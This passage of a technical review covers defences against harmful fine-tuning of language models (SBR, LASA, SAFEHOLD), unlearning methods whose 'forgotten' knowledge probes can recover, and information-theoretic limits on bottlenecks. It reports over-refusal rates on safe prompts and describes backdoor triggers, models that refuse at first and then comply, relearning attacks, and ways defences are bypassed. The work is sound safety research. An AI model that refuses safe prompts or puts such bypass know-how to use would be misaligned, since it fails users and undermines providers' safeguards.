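The third result has a mathematical basis. If G is the gradient of the harmful training loss with respect to the weights, the gradient for B is GA. When G is nonzero, GA is nonzero with probability 1 for a random A, so a small step that lowers the loss almost always exists. This argument covers only the first step, and the eight runs are the evidence that the full training can succeed. The resulting updates were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01, so a defence that blocks a few harmful directions in the weights leaves many others open.

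### Anchoring the last hidden state

However the weights change, the model still chooses every token from the final hidden state at the current position. Each token t has a fixed vector w_t, and its score is

score(t) = h · w_t

where h is that final hidden state. If "I" scores 4 points more than "Sure", the model is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to begin its answer with "I". With the token vectors fixed, fine-tuning can reverse that preference only by changing h.

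SBR holds h in place for a few harmful queries, called anchors. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs each anchor x′ through the original model and stores the final hidden state at the query's last token, h_ref(x′). Fine-tuning then minimises

L = L_task + λ · (1/K) Σ ‖h(x′) − h_ref(x′)‖²

L_task is the usual prediction error on the customer's data, including any harmful examples. K is the number of anchors, 8 by default, and λ is 50. One anchor is a request for instructions on making a homemade bomb. The provider doesn't have to inspect the customer's data, and the extra term lengthens training by only about 7%.

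### Safety and accuracy on the trained tasks

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. Most runs made 20 passes through 1,000 examples. The fine-tuned control used the same data but no anchor term. The table gives percentages. For AlpacaEval, accuracy is the win rate against a reference model.

| Task | Harmful responses: control | Harmful responses: SBR | Task accuracy: control | Task accuracy: SBR |
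|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 67.80 | 5.80 | 94.61 | 94.15 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 69.70 | 5.10 | 91.00 | 90.10 |
| GSM8K | 71.10 | 5.60 | 82.80 | 82.60 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 74.20 | 6.20 | 43.87 | 45.82 |
| Mean | 70.70 | 5.68 | 78.07 | 78.17 |

The control isolates the effect of the anchors well. The best of four rival defences, which constrains the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, averaged 25.1% harmful responses. When the share of harmful data varied from 5% to 30%, SBR kept harmful responses to at most 8.2% on Llama, 6.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3% on Gemma-1.1-7B. In a backdoor test, the training data taught the model to comply only when a query ended in "sudo". With that trigger, the control gave harmful answers 65.7% of the time and SBR 4.7%.

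Average task accuracy was slightly higher with SBR only because of AlpacaEval, with a gain of about two prompts out of the 105 tested. On the other tasks, accuracy fell by less than a point.

These figures measure how well the model learned the task it was trained on. A model trained on film reviews was tested on film reviews, and the group did not check whether it could still write code or answer MMLU questions. Tian and colleagues did test coding ability, using the HumanEval programming problems, after training five models on harmful examples alone. The original models solved 42.0% of the problems on average, the fine-tuned models without a defence 38.2%, and those with SBR 36.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmful training, and SBR did not prevent it.

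### How one anchor can cover many requests

A single randomly chosen anchor cut harmful responses on the film-review task from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to where harmful queries lie in the original model's final layer. The average squared distance from the bomb question was about 2.5 for harmful queries and 6.8 for harmless ones. Holding one point in place should therefore also hold the nearby harmful queries, while leaving the more distant harmless ones free to change.

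The harmless queries in this comparison were film-review prompts from SST-2. They differ from a question about bombs in format and expected answer as well as in harmfulness, so the distances don't show where a harmless question that sounds harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, would fall. Lu and colleagues report no test of over-refusal.

Tian and colleagues tested the models on XSTest. With SBR, Llama-3.2-3B refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B refused 20.5%, compared with 7.6% and 0.4% for the original models. Oddly, the undefended models refused even more after harmful fine-tuning, at 75.9% and 48.6%. The anchors therefore probably did not cause the increase, but they did not fully prevent it either.

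### The layer ablation

Lu and colleagues applied the same kind of constraint to other layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, to test whether the last layer matters.

| Constrained layer | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8 |
| 2 | 76.8 |
| 30 | 55.9 |
| 32 (last) | 5.8 |

The group attributes the failures to bypass paths. Even if training holds the hidden state after layer 30 in place, the two remaining layers can add updates that turn a refusal into compliance. Their attention can also read the hidden states of earlier tokens in the query, which SBR never constrains. No layers remain after layer 32 to make such changes. Consistent with this account, harmful responses fell gradually as the constraint moved up and fewer trainable layers remained above it.

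A difference in scale could also contribute. Hidden states vary in size between layers, particularly across the normalisation that precedes the output, and the paper doesn't mention tuning λ separately for each layer. The same λ may therefore have constrained layer 30 much less than layer 32. Measuring how far the anchors' states moved at each constrained layer would show whether it did. If they did not move at layer 30 and the model still complied, later layers must have restored the harmful behaviour.

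Teo and colleagues' autoencoder worked best at the opposite end of the network, protecting Llama-2 most when placed after the first layer. However, their attacker edited hidden states and did not retrain the model.

### What happens after the first token

Even at the last layer, SBR anchors only the hidden state at the last token of the query, and that state determines just the first token of the answer. The model chooses each later token from a new hidden state that the loss does not constrain. A model could therefore begin with "I'm sorry" and then comply.

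Tian and colleagues observed this in a model fine-tuned on harmful coding data without a defence. For 32 requests, the model gave an initial refusal a probability above 90%. In 22 of these cases, it began by refusing but went on to produce harmful content. Refusals in Lu and colleagues' tests must usually have lasted, because the moderation model evaluated whole responses.

SBR protected models much less under the harsher training used by Tian and colleagues, which had only harmful examples and a learning rate 20 times as high, though far fewer passes through the data. Across five models and three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, average attack success was 73.1% with SBR and 95.1% without a defence. For Llama-3.1-8B on one of the benchmarks, the rates were 48.5% with SBR and 97.0% without a defence.

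The same experiments suggest why. Tian and colleagues' own method, SAFEHOLD, combines two loss terms computed on eight harmful prompts. One keeps the probabilities for the answer's first token close to the original model's, and SBR does much the same through the hidden state. The other trains the model on every token of a stock refusal.

| Defence | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| SBR | 73.1 |
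| First-token probabilities only | 71.9 |
| Complete refusal only | 43.3 |
| Both terms (SAFEHOLD) | 23.1 |

The two methods gave almost the same result when they constrained the first token, and training on the rest of the refusal helped far more. The unprotected later tokens are therefore a likely reason for SBR's weakness here, although Tian and colleagues do not report how its harmful answers began. They also reimplemented SBR themselves and had an interest in their own method's success. A natural extension would anchor the hidden states along a complete refusal, which would require storing more of them.

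### Who has to control the training

SBR works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning, because anyone who has the weights can leave out the anchor term. Defences that a developer applies before releasing a model don't reliably solve this problem. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six such defences on four open models and continued harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, though one defence kept harmfulness low on one model.

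Hosted fine-tuning is also becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. SBR remains relevant to other providers and to companies that fine-tune models for their own staff.

Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the original model must already refuse the anchors, since SBR only preserves its behaviour, and that SBR doesn't address jailbreaks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that defences for one phase of fine-tuning rarely protect against attacks in another.

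### Finding a layer organised by meaning

Harmful fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing, and in some languages safety training never properly established that link. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in English, Chinese and Korean. The model then almost never gave harmful answers in those languages, but with most standard training methods it still answered about half of the harmful requests in Swahili.

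They reasoned that a model may understand a Swahili request well enough to recognise harm, even though its refusals depend on features of the training languages. Their method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA), looks for the layer where hidden states depend most on meaning and least on language. The group translates a set of queries into several languages and computes the silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits the data:

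s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each hidden state, a is the average distance to the other members of its group, and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means the state is closer to another group than to its own.

LASA computes the score twice, first grouping each query with its translations and then grouping queries by language. Suppose a Swahili question lies an average of 2 units from its translations and 5 from the nearest other question. Its score for meaning is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. If it lies 6 units from other Swahili questions and 5 from the nearest other language, its score for language is (5 − 6)/6, or about −0.17. LASA averages each score over all the hidden states in a layer and selects the layer where the score for meaning exceeds the score for language by the most.

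The selected layer was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across seven models, it was between 44% and 68% of the way up. In the layers above it, the states grouped by language again before the model produced its answer. Information about the language must therefore have passed through the selected layer, so that layer reorganises information without removing it.

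### From a harm signal to a refusal

Yang and colleagues freeze the model and train a small network, the interpreter, to classify hidden states at the selected layer as benign or malicious. They then train the model to answer using the interpreter's output, z. In the formal loss, each response depends on both the prompt and z, but the implementation is simpler. If the interpreter flags a query, the system inserts a fixed sentence before the response, stating that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, it inserts nothing.

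The inserted sentence adds at most one bit, and the model still receives the complete prompt. LASA is therefore similar to Safe Transformer's control channel, and even more similar to Si and colleagues' switch, but it adds a classifier to operate the switch.

The group trained the final stage with three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT) and two methods that learn from judgements of better and worse answers (ORPO and KTO). The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over ten languages and two sets of harmful prompts. Each control used the same training method without the interpreter.

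| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B: control | Llama-3.1-8B: LASA | Qwen2.5-7B: control | Qwen2.5-7B: LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| ORPO | 4.7 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.1 |

Before any of this training, the rates were 24.7% for Llama and 18.8% for Qwen. Ordinary safety training accounts for most of Llama's drop to 2.8%, since it reached 4.4% without the interpreter. But LASA improved on the control in all six comparisons, so the interpreter evidently contributed.

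Much of LASA's contribution came from Swahili. With KTO, LASA reduced attack success in Swahili from 22% to 12% on Llama and from 65% to 19% on Qwen. If Swahili is left out, the standard version of LASA averages 2.4% on Qwen, slightly worse than the 2.1% for ordinary ORPO. The automatic judge, GPT-4o, was also least reliable in Swahili, agreeing with human labels on only 80% of a small sample. That error rate makes the exact figures uncertain but could hardly account for the 46-point drop on Qwen.

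The interpreter's position mattered too. When the group trained it on Llama's last layer, average attack success was 8.0%, worse than KTO alone. Two layers near the input and another near the output also did worse than the selected layer. The group didn't test the selected layer's close neighbours, so the results support using a middle layer but don't show that the silhouette rule finds the best one.

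SBR failed at the middle layers, and LASA did badly at the last. These results are compatible because SBR has to prevent later layers from undoing its constraint, while LASA only has to use a signal that is similar across languages.

### How far languages share a representation of harm

LASA can work only where the model understands the language. In the Qwen2.5 models, the interpreter's accuracy on Swahili rose with the model's Swahili MMLU score and then levelled off. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found little sign of a shared harm signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the refusal direction in English (r_en) and its counterpart in each other language (r_lang), and computed

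share of the English signal retained = (r_lang · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

At layer 16, this was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language. Swahili in Llama was the exception at about 27%. In Qwen2.5, it was about −1% for Swahili, yet LASA sharply reduced attack success in that language. This could be because Oppong and colleagues measured a single direction derived from English at a fixed layer, whereas LASA's interpreter learned from three languages at a layer chosen for each model. Oppong and colleagues' results still give reason to doubt that LASA would transfer as well to Twi or Hausa, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

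*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that safety-related features were strongest in the late layers of three models. Only Llama had peaks in the middle layers, in three of eight languages. The layer that best captures meaning may not be the one where harm is easiest to detect, although a weaker signal in the middle layers could still generalise better across languages.

Refusals can also be extended to new languages without a special layer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) has a model learn from its own safer behaviour in high-resource languages, and reports similar transfer to low-resource languages absent from training. Neither paper's results allow a direct comparison of the two approaches.

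### General ability and harmless prompts

Yang and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, and MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10. The published results seem to have the MGSM and MT-Bench headings swapped, and the table below corrects this.

| Test | Llama: original | Llama: LASA | Qwen: original | Qwen: LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English | 65.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
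| MMLU, other languages | 48.5 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| MGSM, English | 87.2 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| MGSM, other languages | 66.3 | 67.3 | 61.1 | 59.4 |
| MT-Bench, English | 7.41 | 7.54 | 7.89 | 7.80 |
| MT-Bench, other languages | 5.69 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 6.21 |

Any loss of capability was small. The paper reports a higher overall average for both models, but that average combines percentages with scores out of 10. Qwen's whole increase comes from MMLU, while its scores on the other two tests fell slightly. Safety training is unlikely to have taught Qwen enough to gain 9.5 points on MMLU in other languages, so a change in how it formats its answers may be responsible. Results for the controls would show whether the interpreter contributed to these changes.

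The paper includes no over-refusal test, although a false alarm from the interpreter gives the model an explicit instruction to refuse. The safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the general data from another collection. If the interpreter was trained on these two sources, it could have learned the same kind of shortcut as Safe Transformer's classifier.

The interpreter is also less reliable when the harm is only implied. On prompts partly written in emoji, attacks on LASA succeeded 3% of the time when the emoji closely matched the original words. When the model had to infer the meaning, the rate was 11%, compared with 4% for ordinary ORPO.

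## Removing selected knowledge by compressing representations

Machine unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas SBR and LASA leave it in place and control whether the model refuses. A developer chooses a forget set, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. Retraining it from scratch without that data would achieve this but is too expensive for large models, so researchers look for approximations that need less compute.

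*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of selected data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which only keeps information out of the model's outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that suppression and refusal training should not count as unlearning, because the model may still hold the knowledge. The difference matters most for open models, since anyone with the weights can look for suppressed knowledge inside the network or retrain the model to express it.

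An information bottleneck could in principle remove selected knowledge by passing on information about the retain set and blocking information about the forget set. How much it removes depends on its position in the network, because the layers before it may still hold all the information it blocks.

### A bottleneck near the end of an image classifier

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, froze a trained classifier and inserted a small transformation f after its penultimate layer. The transformation turns each hidden state z into z′ = f(z), which has the same width. The last layer receives only z′, so there is no bypass path. They start from two conditions:

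I(Z′; Z | X_r) = 0 and I(Z′; X_f) = 0

X_r is an input from the retain set, and X_f is an input from the forget set. The condition on X_f means that z′ contains no information about which forget example produced it. The condition on X_r is meant to preserve the retained data, but it cannot do so here because the input completely determines the hidden state. The quantity in that condition is therefore zero for every f, including one that erases everything.

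The losses they actually train with are more sensible. They replace both quantities with variational upper bounds and treat each hidden state as the centre of a Gaussian with a variance of 1, which turns the KL divergences into squared distances:

L_r = ½ · average of ‖z_r − f(z_r)‖²

L_f = ½ · average of ‖z − f(z_f)‖²

L = L_r + βL_f, with β = 0.001

L_r penalizes changes to the hidden states of retained examples. L_f compares each transformed forget example with examples from the whole dataset, so it is lowest when f sends every forget example to the dataset's average. At that minimum the mutual information is zero, but L_f still equals half the total variance of the hidden states. A trained model's value of L_f therefore can't show that little information remains. The bounds also assume Gaussian noise that the training procedure never adds, so small differences between forget examples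 may remain.

All the experiments used image classifiers, apart from a small demonstration on synthetic data. Almudévar and Ortega leave language models to future work. The table gives test accuracy in percent after they removed whole classes.

| Dataset and classes removed | Retained classes: original | Retrained | With f | Forgotten classes: original | Retrained | With f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
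| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 of 100 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 of 200 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The transformation lowered accuracy on the retained classes by at most one point and, on Tiny ImageNet, was 233 times as fast as retraining. Another version, which needs no retained data, uses the last layer's weights in place of the class averages. It was about as effective at forgetting but lowered retained accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 51.6%. However, forgetting a whole class is easy to imitate at the output, since deleting its label from the possible answers would also reduce accuracy on it to zero.

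In a harder test, the model had to forget a random 10% of the training images while keeping their classes. Almudévar and Ortega measured how well an attacker could tell whether an image had been in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack scored 58.0% against the original model, 57.7% after unlearning and 54.2% against a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, unlearning slightly raised the score. Tiny ImageNet was the only dataset on which unlearning closed more than half of the gap to the retrained model.

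They also acknowledge that z still encodes the forget set, because the earlier layers have not changed. Anyone with the weights can read z before it reaches f, so the method protects only models that users access through an interface.

### Why a clean output proves little

Some information-based methods for language models apply their objectives to outputs and do not directly limit what the hidden states contain. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's average next-token predictions on retained text with its predictions on the retained text and the text to be forgotten, combined, and penalises any difference. If an authorised newspaper article and an unauthorised one cover the same event, the model can keep the shared facts and lose only what the unauthorised article added. *CAP* (2026) trains prompts that suppress the target knowledge, using a bottleneck objective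 computed from the model's responses.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical argument that outputs and hidden states can differ greatly in this respect. Let S be a sensitive fact, R the final hidden state, O the next token and C the text so far. Suppose S shifts the hidden state along a direction v, with average position μ_S for each value of S and Gaussian noise of variance τ² around it. Their two bounds are

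I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;O | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, which equals the variance when μ_S is Gaussian. The number ε measures how much a step along v changes the tokens' scores relative to one another. If a step raises every score equally, ε is zero and the probabilities stay the same. The first bound guarantees a minimum of information in the hidden state, and the second limits what the output can reveal.

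For example, if μ_S is Gaussian with a variance of 15 and τ² is 1, the hidden state contains at least 2 bits about S. With ε = 0.01, the output contains at most about 0.002 bits about S. An unlearning method can therefore remove nearly all information about S from the output by making the last layer insensitive to v, without removing any from the hidden state.

The bounds as stated are not quite comparable, because only the second conditions on the context C. In an ordinary transformer, the context determines the hidden state, so once C is known, the sampled token adds no information about the secret S, even if the model recites it. The proof also works without conditioning on C, as long as the noise and the rest of the hidden state are independent of S. The bounds can then be compared as intended, though real hidden states are unlikely to meet this assumption exactly.

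To test whether this happens in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer, or probe, on the hidden states at each layer of models that had already undergone unlearning. Each probe learned from 80% of the forget set's questions and had to generate answers to the rest. The tests covered three benchmarks:

- TOFU contains questions about fictitious authors.
- MUSE-News contains BBC articles and questions about them.
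- WMDP-Bio covers hazardous biology.

On all three, the probes recovered information that the models' outputs no longer revealed. One question asked for the year of a party. After unlearning with NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the forget text, the model answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where amplifying features in intermediate layers restored much of the supposedly forgotten information for most of 12 unlearning methods.

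The probes may overstate how much the language models retained, because each probe was trained on most of the forget set. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a probe could learn about an author from some questions and use that on others. Applying the same probes to a model that never saw the forget set would show how much the probes learn from their own training, but the paper reports no such control.

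### Training against a probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues' remedy, PARS, trains the model to defeat probes at four layers. It minimises

L_forget + αL_retain − β · (average probe loss)

while the probes keep learning to recover the forget text. Sun and colleagues used a similar contest to keep concepts out of their unlabelled layer. L_forget is the loss from NPO, so NPO by itself is a good control for the effect of the probes. The table shows scores on MUSE-News. Lower is better in every row except the last. Relearning means 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set.

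| Measure | Original | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Answers about forgotten articles | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| Leakage across 64 sampled answers | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |
| Verbatim recall after relearning | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Answers after relearning | – | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Answers about retained articles | 55.2 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

Compared with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, PARS made verbatim text harder to relearn with almost no further loss of utility. But both methods reduced the original score on retained articles by about a quarter, and PARS added about two hours of training. According to the paper's text, PARS reduced relearned verbatim recall by 61% compared with SAM, but the scores in its table (41.3 for SAM and 26.8 for PARS) imply 35%.

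On TOFU, PARS scored 13.0 on forgotten facts, lower than NPO's 18.6, but both scored 20.4 after relearning. On retained questions, PARS scored 34.7, up from the original model's 30.9, probably because it also trains on retained answers. The evaluation included no test of general ability such as MMLU.

PARS evidently did not remove all the knowledge. On TOFU, unlearning reduced the leakage score across 64 sampled answers only from 84.3 to 73.7. Some of the remaining score could come from lucky guesses, and relearning also teaches a model facts it never knew. Scores for a retrained model would show how much of either result reflects remaining knowledge.

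Defeating one kind of probe also doesn't guarantee defeating another. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a tiny autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers. They trained it to stop outputting one feature while keeping the encoder fixed. The output then detected the feature no better than chance (AUC 0.505), but restoring a single bias raised the AUC to 0.815.

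When training could also change the encoder, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe did little better than chance (0.511). A more flexible probe made of decision trees still reached 0.722. Adding noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's original typical size reduced that probe's score to 0.502. Without noise, a very weak signal can remain readable. The experiment shows why a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed, though Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

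### Training for statistical independence

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, avoid choosing a probe. Their method, PINT, tries to make the final hidden state statistically independent of the token that comes next in the forget text. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For m positions in the text, this is

HSIC = (1/m²) · trace(KHLH)

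K contains the similarity of each pair of hidden states, from 0 to 1. L contains a 1 for each pair of positions with the same next token and a 0 for every other pair. H subtracts the averages. The score is high when positions with the same next token have similar hidden states.

Suppose two positions precede "doctor" and two precede "teacher". HSIC is 0.25 if the hidden states form two distant clusters that match the tokens. It is 0 if all four states are identical, or if they form two clusters that each contain one "doctor" position and one "teacher" position. The states can therefore differ, as long as the differences don't indicate the next token.

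RMU, a widely used method, pushes all hidden states for the forget set towards one random vector. PINT instead minimises λ · HSIC plus the average squared change in the hidden states for retained text, where λ sets the strength of forgetting.

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that

EM − EM⊥ ≤ C √HSIC

EM is the share of forgotten tokens that the model predicts correctly, and EM⊥ is the share it would predict correctly if its predictions were unrelated to the text. C depends on the model and could grow during training, which would weaken the guarantee. In the experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC.

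PINT's clearest advantage over RMU appeared when a model had to forget one fact about a person and keep another. The model learned the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people and then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them. Both methods reduced accuracy on occupations nearly to chance. Accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 97% with PINT and to 19% with RMU.

The group compared PINT with six methods on eight benchmarks, using about 2,400 settings so that no method's result depended on a lucky choice of settings. They scored each method's whole trade-off between forgetting and utility, where 1 means complete forgetting with no loss of utility. PINT averaged 0.95, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.90. In one test, the model had to forget random noise from its pretraining data. PINT made the noise statistically undetectable and kept 91% of the model's utility,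 while the best of the other methods kept 63%.

On Llama-3-70B, PINT reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity from 53.0% to 27.6%, where guessing would score 25%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. Unlearning was much harder on MUSE-News, where every method, including PINT, reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a retrained model.

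The cybersecurity result is still mainly evidence about the model's outputs. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that RMU had lower accuracy than two other methods on WMDP-Bio's multiple-choice questions, yet leaked more when a probe generated free-form answers. Shkabrii and colleagues did test hidden states on TOFU, where linear probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any other method. But they trained the probes only on retained text, so the probes are weaker than ones trained on the forget set.

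PINT also constrains only the final hidden state. On TOFU and MUSE, it updated every layer, so late layers could learn to hide information that earlier layers still contain. A low HSIC score does not prove independence either, because the similarity measure is scaled to the typical distance between hidden states, and much smaller differences barely affect it. The tree probe in Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder detected a weak signal of this kind.

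Even a hidden state with no trace of the forget text would not prove that the weights had lost the knowledge, since a different prompt might still bring it out. Relearning attacks test this more directly, but the PINT experiments did not include one, so it is unknown how quickly an attacker could restore the 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge of cybersecurity.

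## When limiting information can separate harm from ability

PINT suppressed answers about hazardous cybersecurity with almost no loss of general ability, but unlearning news articles caused a much larger loss. One possible reason for such differences is how strongly the unwanted information depends on the information that ordinary tasks need. This dependence limits what any bottleneck can achieve.

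### The least that removal can cost

Let X be the input, S the safety signal and Y the task content. A bottleneck computes a code Z from X, perhaps with added noise. Suppose that Z contains no information about S, so I(Z;S) = 0. Then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y|S) ≤ I(X;Y|S) ≤ H(Y|S)

The first step holds because Y and S together provide at least as much information about Z as Y does alone. The chain rule then splits the total into two parts, one of which is zero by assumption. The next inequality is the data processing inequality, applied separately to harmful and harmless requests. The last inequality holds because, once S is known, the input can't provide more information about Y than the uncertainty that remains. A code with no information about S can therefore keep only the information about Y that S doesn't already provide. If the code leaks δ bits about S, the limit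 rises by δ.

In the earlier example of four equally likely requests, knowing whether a request was harmful gave no clue to its topic. H(Y|S) was then the full 1 bit, and a code could drop the safety signal and keep the topic. Now suppose that chemistry and computing are still equally common, but 90% of chemistry requests are harmful and 90% of computing requests are harmless. The limit becomes

H(Y|S) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

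More than half of the information about the topic has to go, however wide the channel is.

Even 0.47 bits is too optimistic here. A bit that records whether a request is typical (harmful chemistry or harmless computing) carries no information about harm, because 90% of both harmful and harmless requests are typical. Combined with S, it identifies the topic exactly, but alone it carries no information about the topic, because 90% of requests on each topic are typical.

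*On Perfect Privacy* (2017) shows that, for finite data, a linear program gives the exact maximum. *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* (2023) gives the version for an encoder that receives both variables. In this example, that maximum is 0.2 bits. The best encoder always sends the topic of an atypical request, sends the topic of a typical one a ninth of the time, and otherwise sends a blank. It therefore sends "chemistry" for 10% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the same is true of "computing". An encoder that receives only the topic can send nothing useful, because any information about the topic is also information about harm.

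| Share of requests that are typical | Upper limit, H(Y∣S) | Best code if the encoder sees both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

These losses look severe because Y is only one bit. The limit requires a code to lose I(Y;S), which is at most H(S), or one bit for a yes-or-no label. An ordinary request contains far more than one bit of task content, so deleting a harm label could in principle remove very little of it. In practice, training may not find a code that loses so little, and later layers may not be able to use it.

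If we delete a body of dangerous facts, F, instead of S, the loss can be thousands of bits. If F determines the answer Y to a legitimate biology question, then H(Y|F) = 0, and a code that contains no information about F can contain none about Y, whatever the architecture or training method.

### Refusal needs the safety signal

If a channel removes all information about whether a request is harmful (S), a model that responds using only the channel's output (Z) will refuse harmful and harmless requests at the same rate. If it refuses 95% of harmful requests, it will also refuse 95% of harmless ones.

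If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, a model that refuses 95% of the harmful ones and only 5% of the harmless ones makes decisions that contain about 0.71 bits of information about S (whether a request is harmful). The channel must let at least that much through, so designs that remove information have to target something other than S, such as role-play or a set of facts. The limit then applies to information about that target, and the effect on ability depends on how much harmless tasks need that information.

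### Dimensions and bits

The limit is on bits, but several of the designs restrict the number of dimensions. Teo and colleagues' autoencoder leaves Llama-2 with 2,048 numbers at every token position. At 16 bits per number, these can hold up to 32,768 bits, while identifying one of Llama-2's 32,000 possible tokens takes only about 15 bits.

Reducing the number of dimensions limits rank. A linear map from 4,096 numbers to 2,048 erases at least 2,048 directions, and anything that varied only along those directions is lost. But earlier layers can learn to move information into the directions that survive. A nonlinear encoder can also pack several quantities into one number. For example, 100a + b stores two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 99, and fits in a single 16-bit value.

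In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues tested how much text a language model can recover from one vector. They froze the model, placed a vector in front of a text, and trained the vector to improve the model's predictions of the text. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted over 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one.

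| Model | Numbers in the vector | Tokens recovered: books | Tokens recovered: random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 |

The model can guess some of a book's text from its knowledge of English, so the random words are a better test of what the vector holds. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. A bottleneck that compresses each token position separately provides one vector per token.

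Kuratov and colleagues optimised a new vector for every text, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a trained encoder would do. They note that existing trained compressors usually achieve a lossless ratio of no more than about ten tokens per vector. Their vectors were also inputs to the model, not hidden states from the middle of it. For Llama-3.2-1B, the measured information gain was less than a tenth of the nominal 32,768 bits. Still, a hidden state cut to half its original width has ample room for an entire harmful request.

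Noise or discrete codes are what limit bits. With K numbers of signal variance P and Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most that can get through is

(K/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits

For 2,048 numbers with noise as strong as the signal, the information limit is 1,024 bits. Lowering the limit to 10 bits would take noise with about 147 times the signal's variance, whereas replacing the numbers with ten binary digits sets the same limit directly. Safe Transformer's safety bit also limits information by using a binary digit rather than noise.

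A tight limit restricts how much information gets through, but only the training objective favours one kind of information over another. One bit could hold the harm label, the topic or the first letter of the prompt.

### Other routes to later layers

Let W stand for everything that later layers receive besides the code Z. Together, the two reveal

I(Z,W;S) = I(W;S) + I(Z;S|W) ≥ I(W;S)

Compressing Z can therefore never bring the total below what W already contains. It limits only the information that has no other route. If W is the uncompressed residual stream, the bottleneck removes nothing, even if Z is a constant.

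A probe has to read all the routes at once, including any hidden states that attention can still reach at other token positions, because routes that reveal nothing about harm separately can reveal it together. Suppose Z is the result of a fair coin toss, and W is the same result for harmless requests and the opposite result for harmful ones. Neither Z nor W alone shows whether a request is harmful, but comparing them always does.

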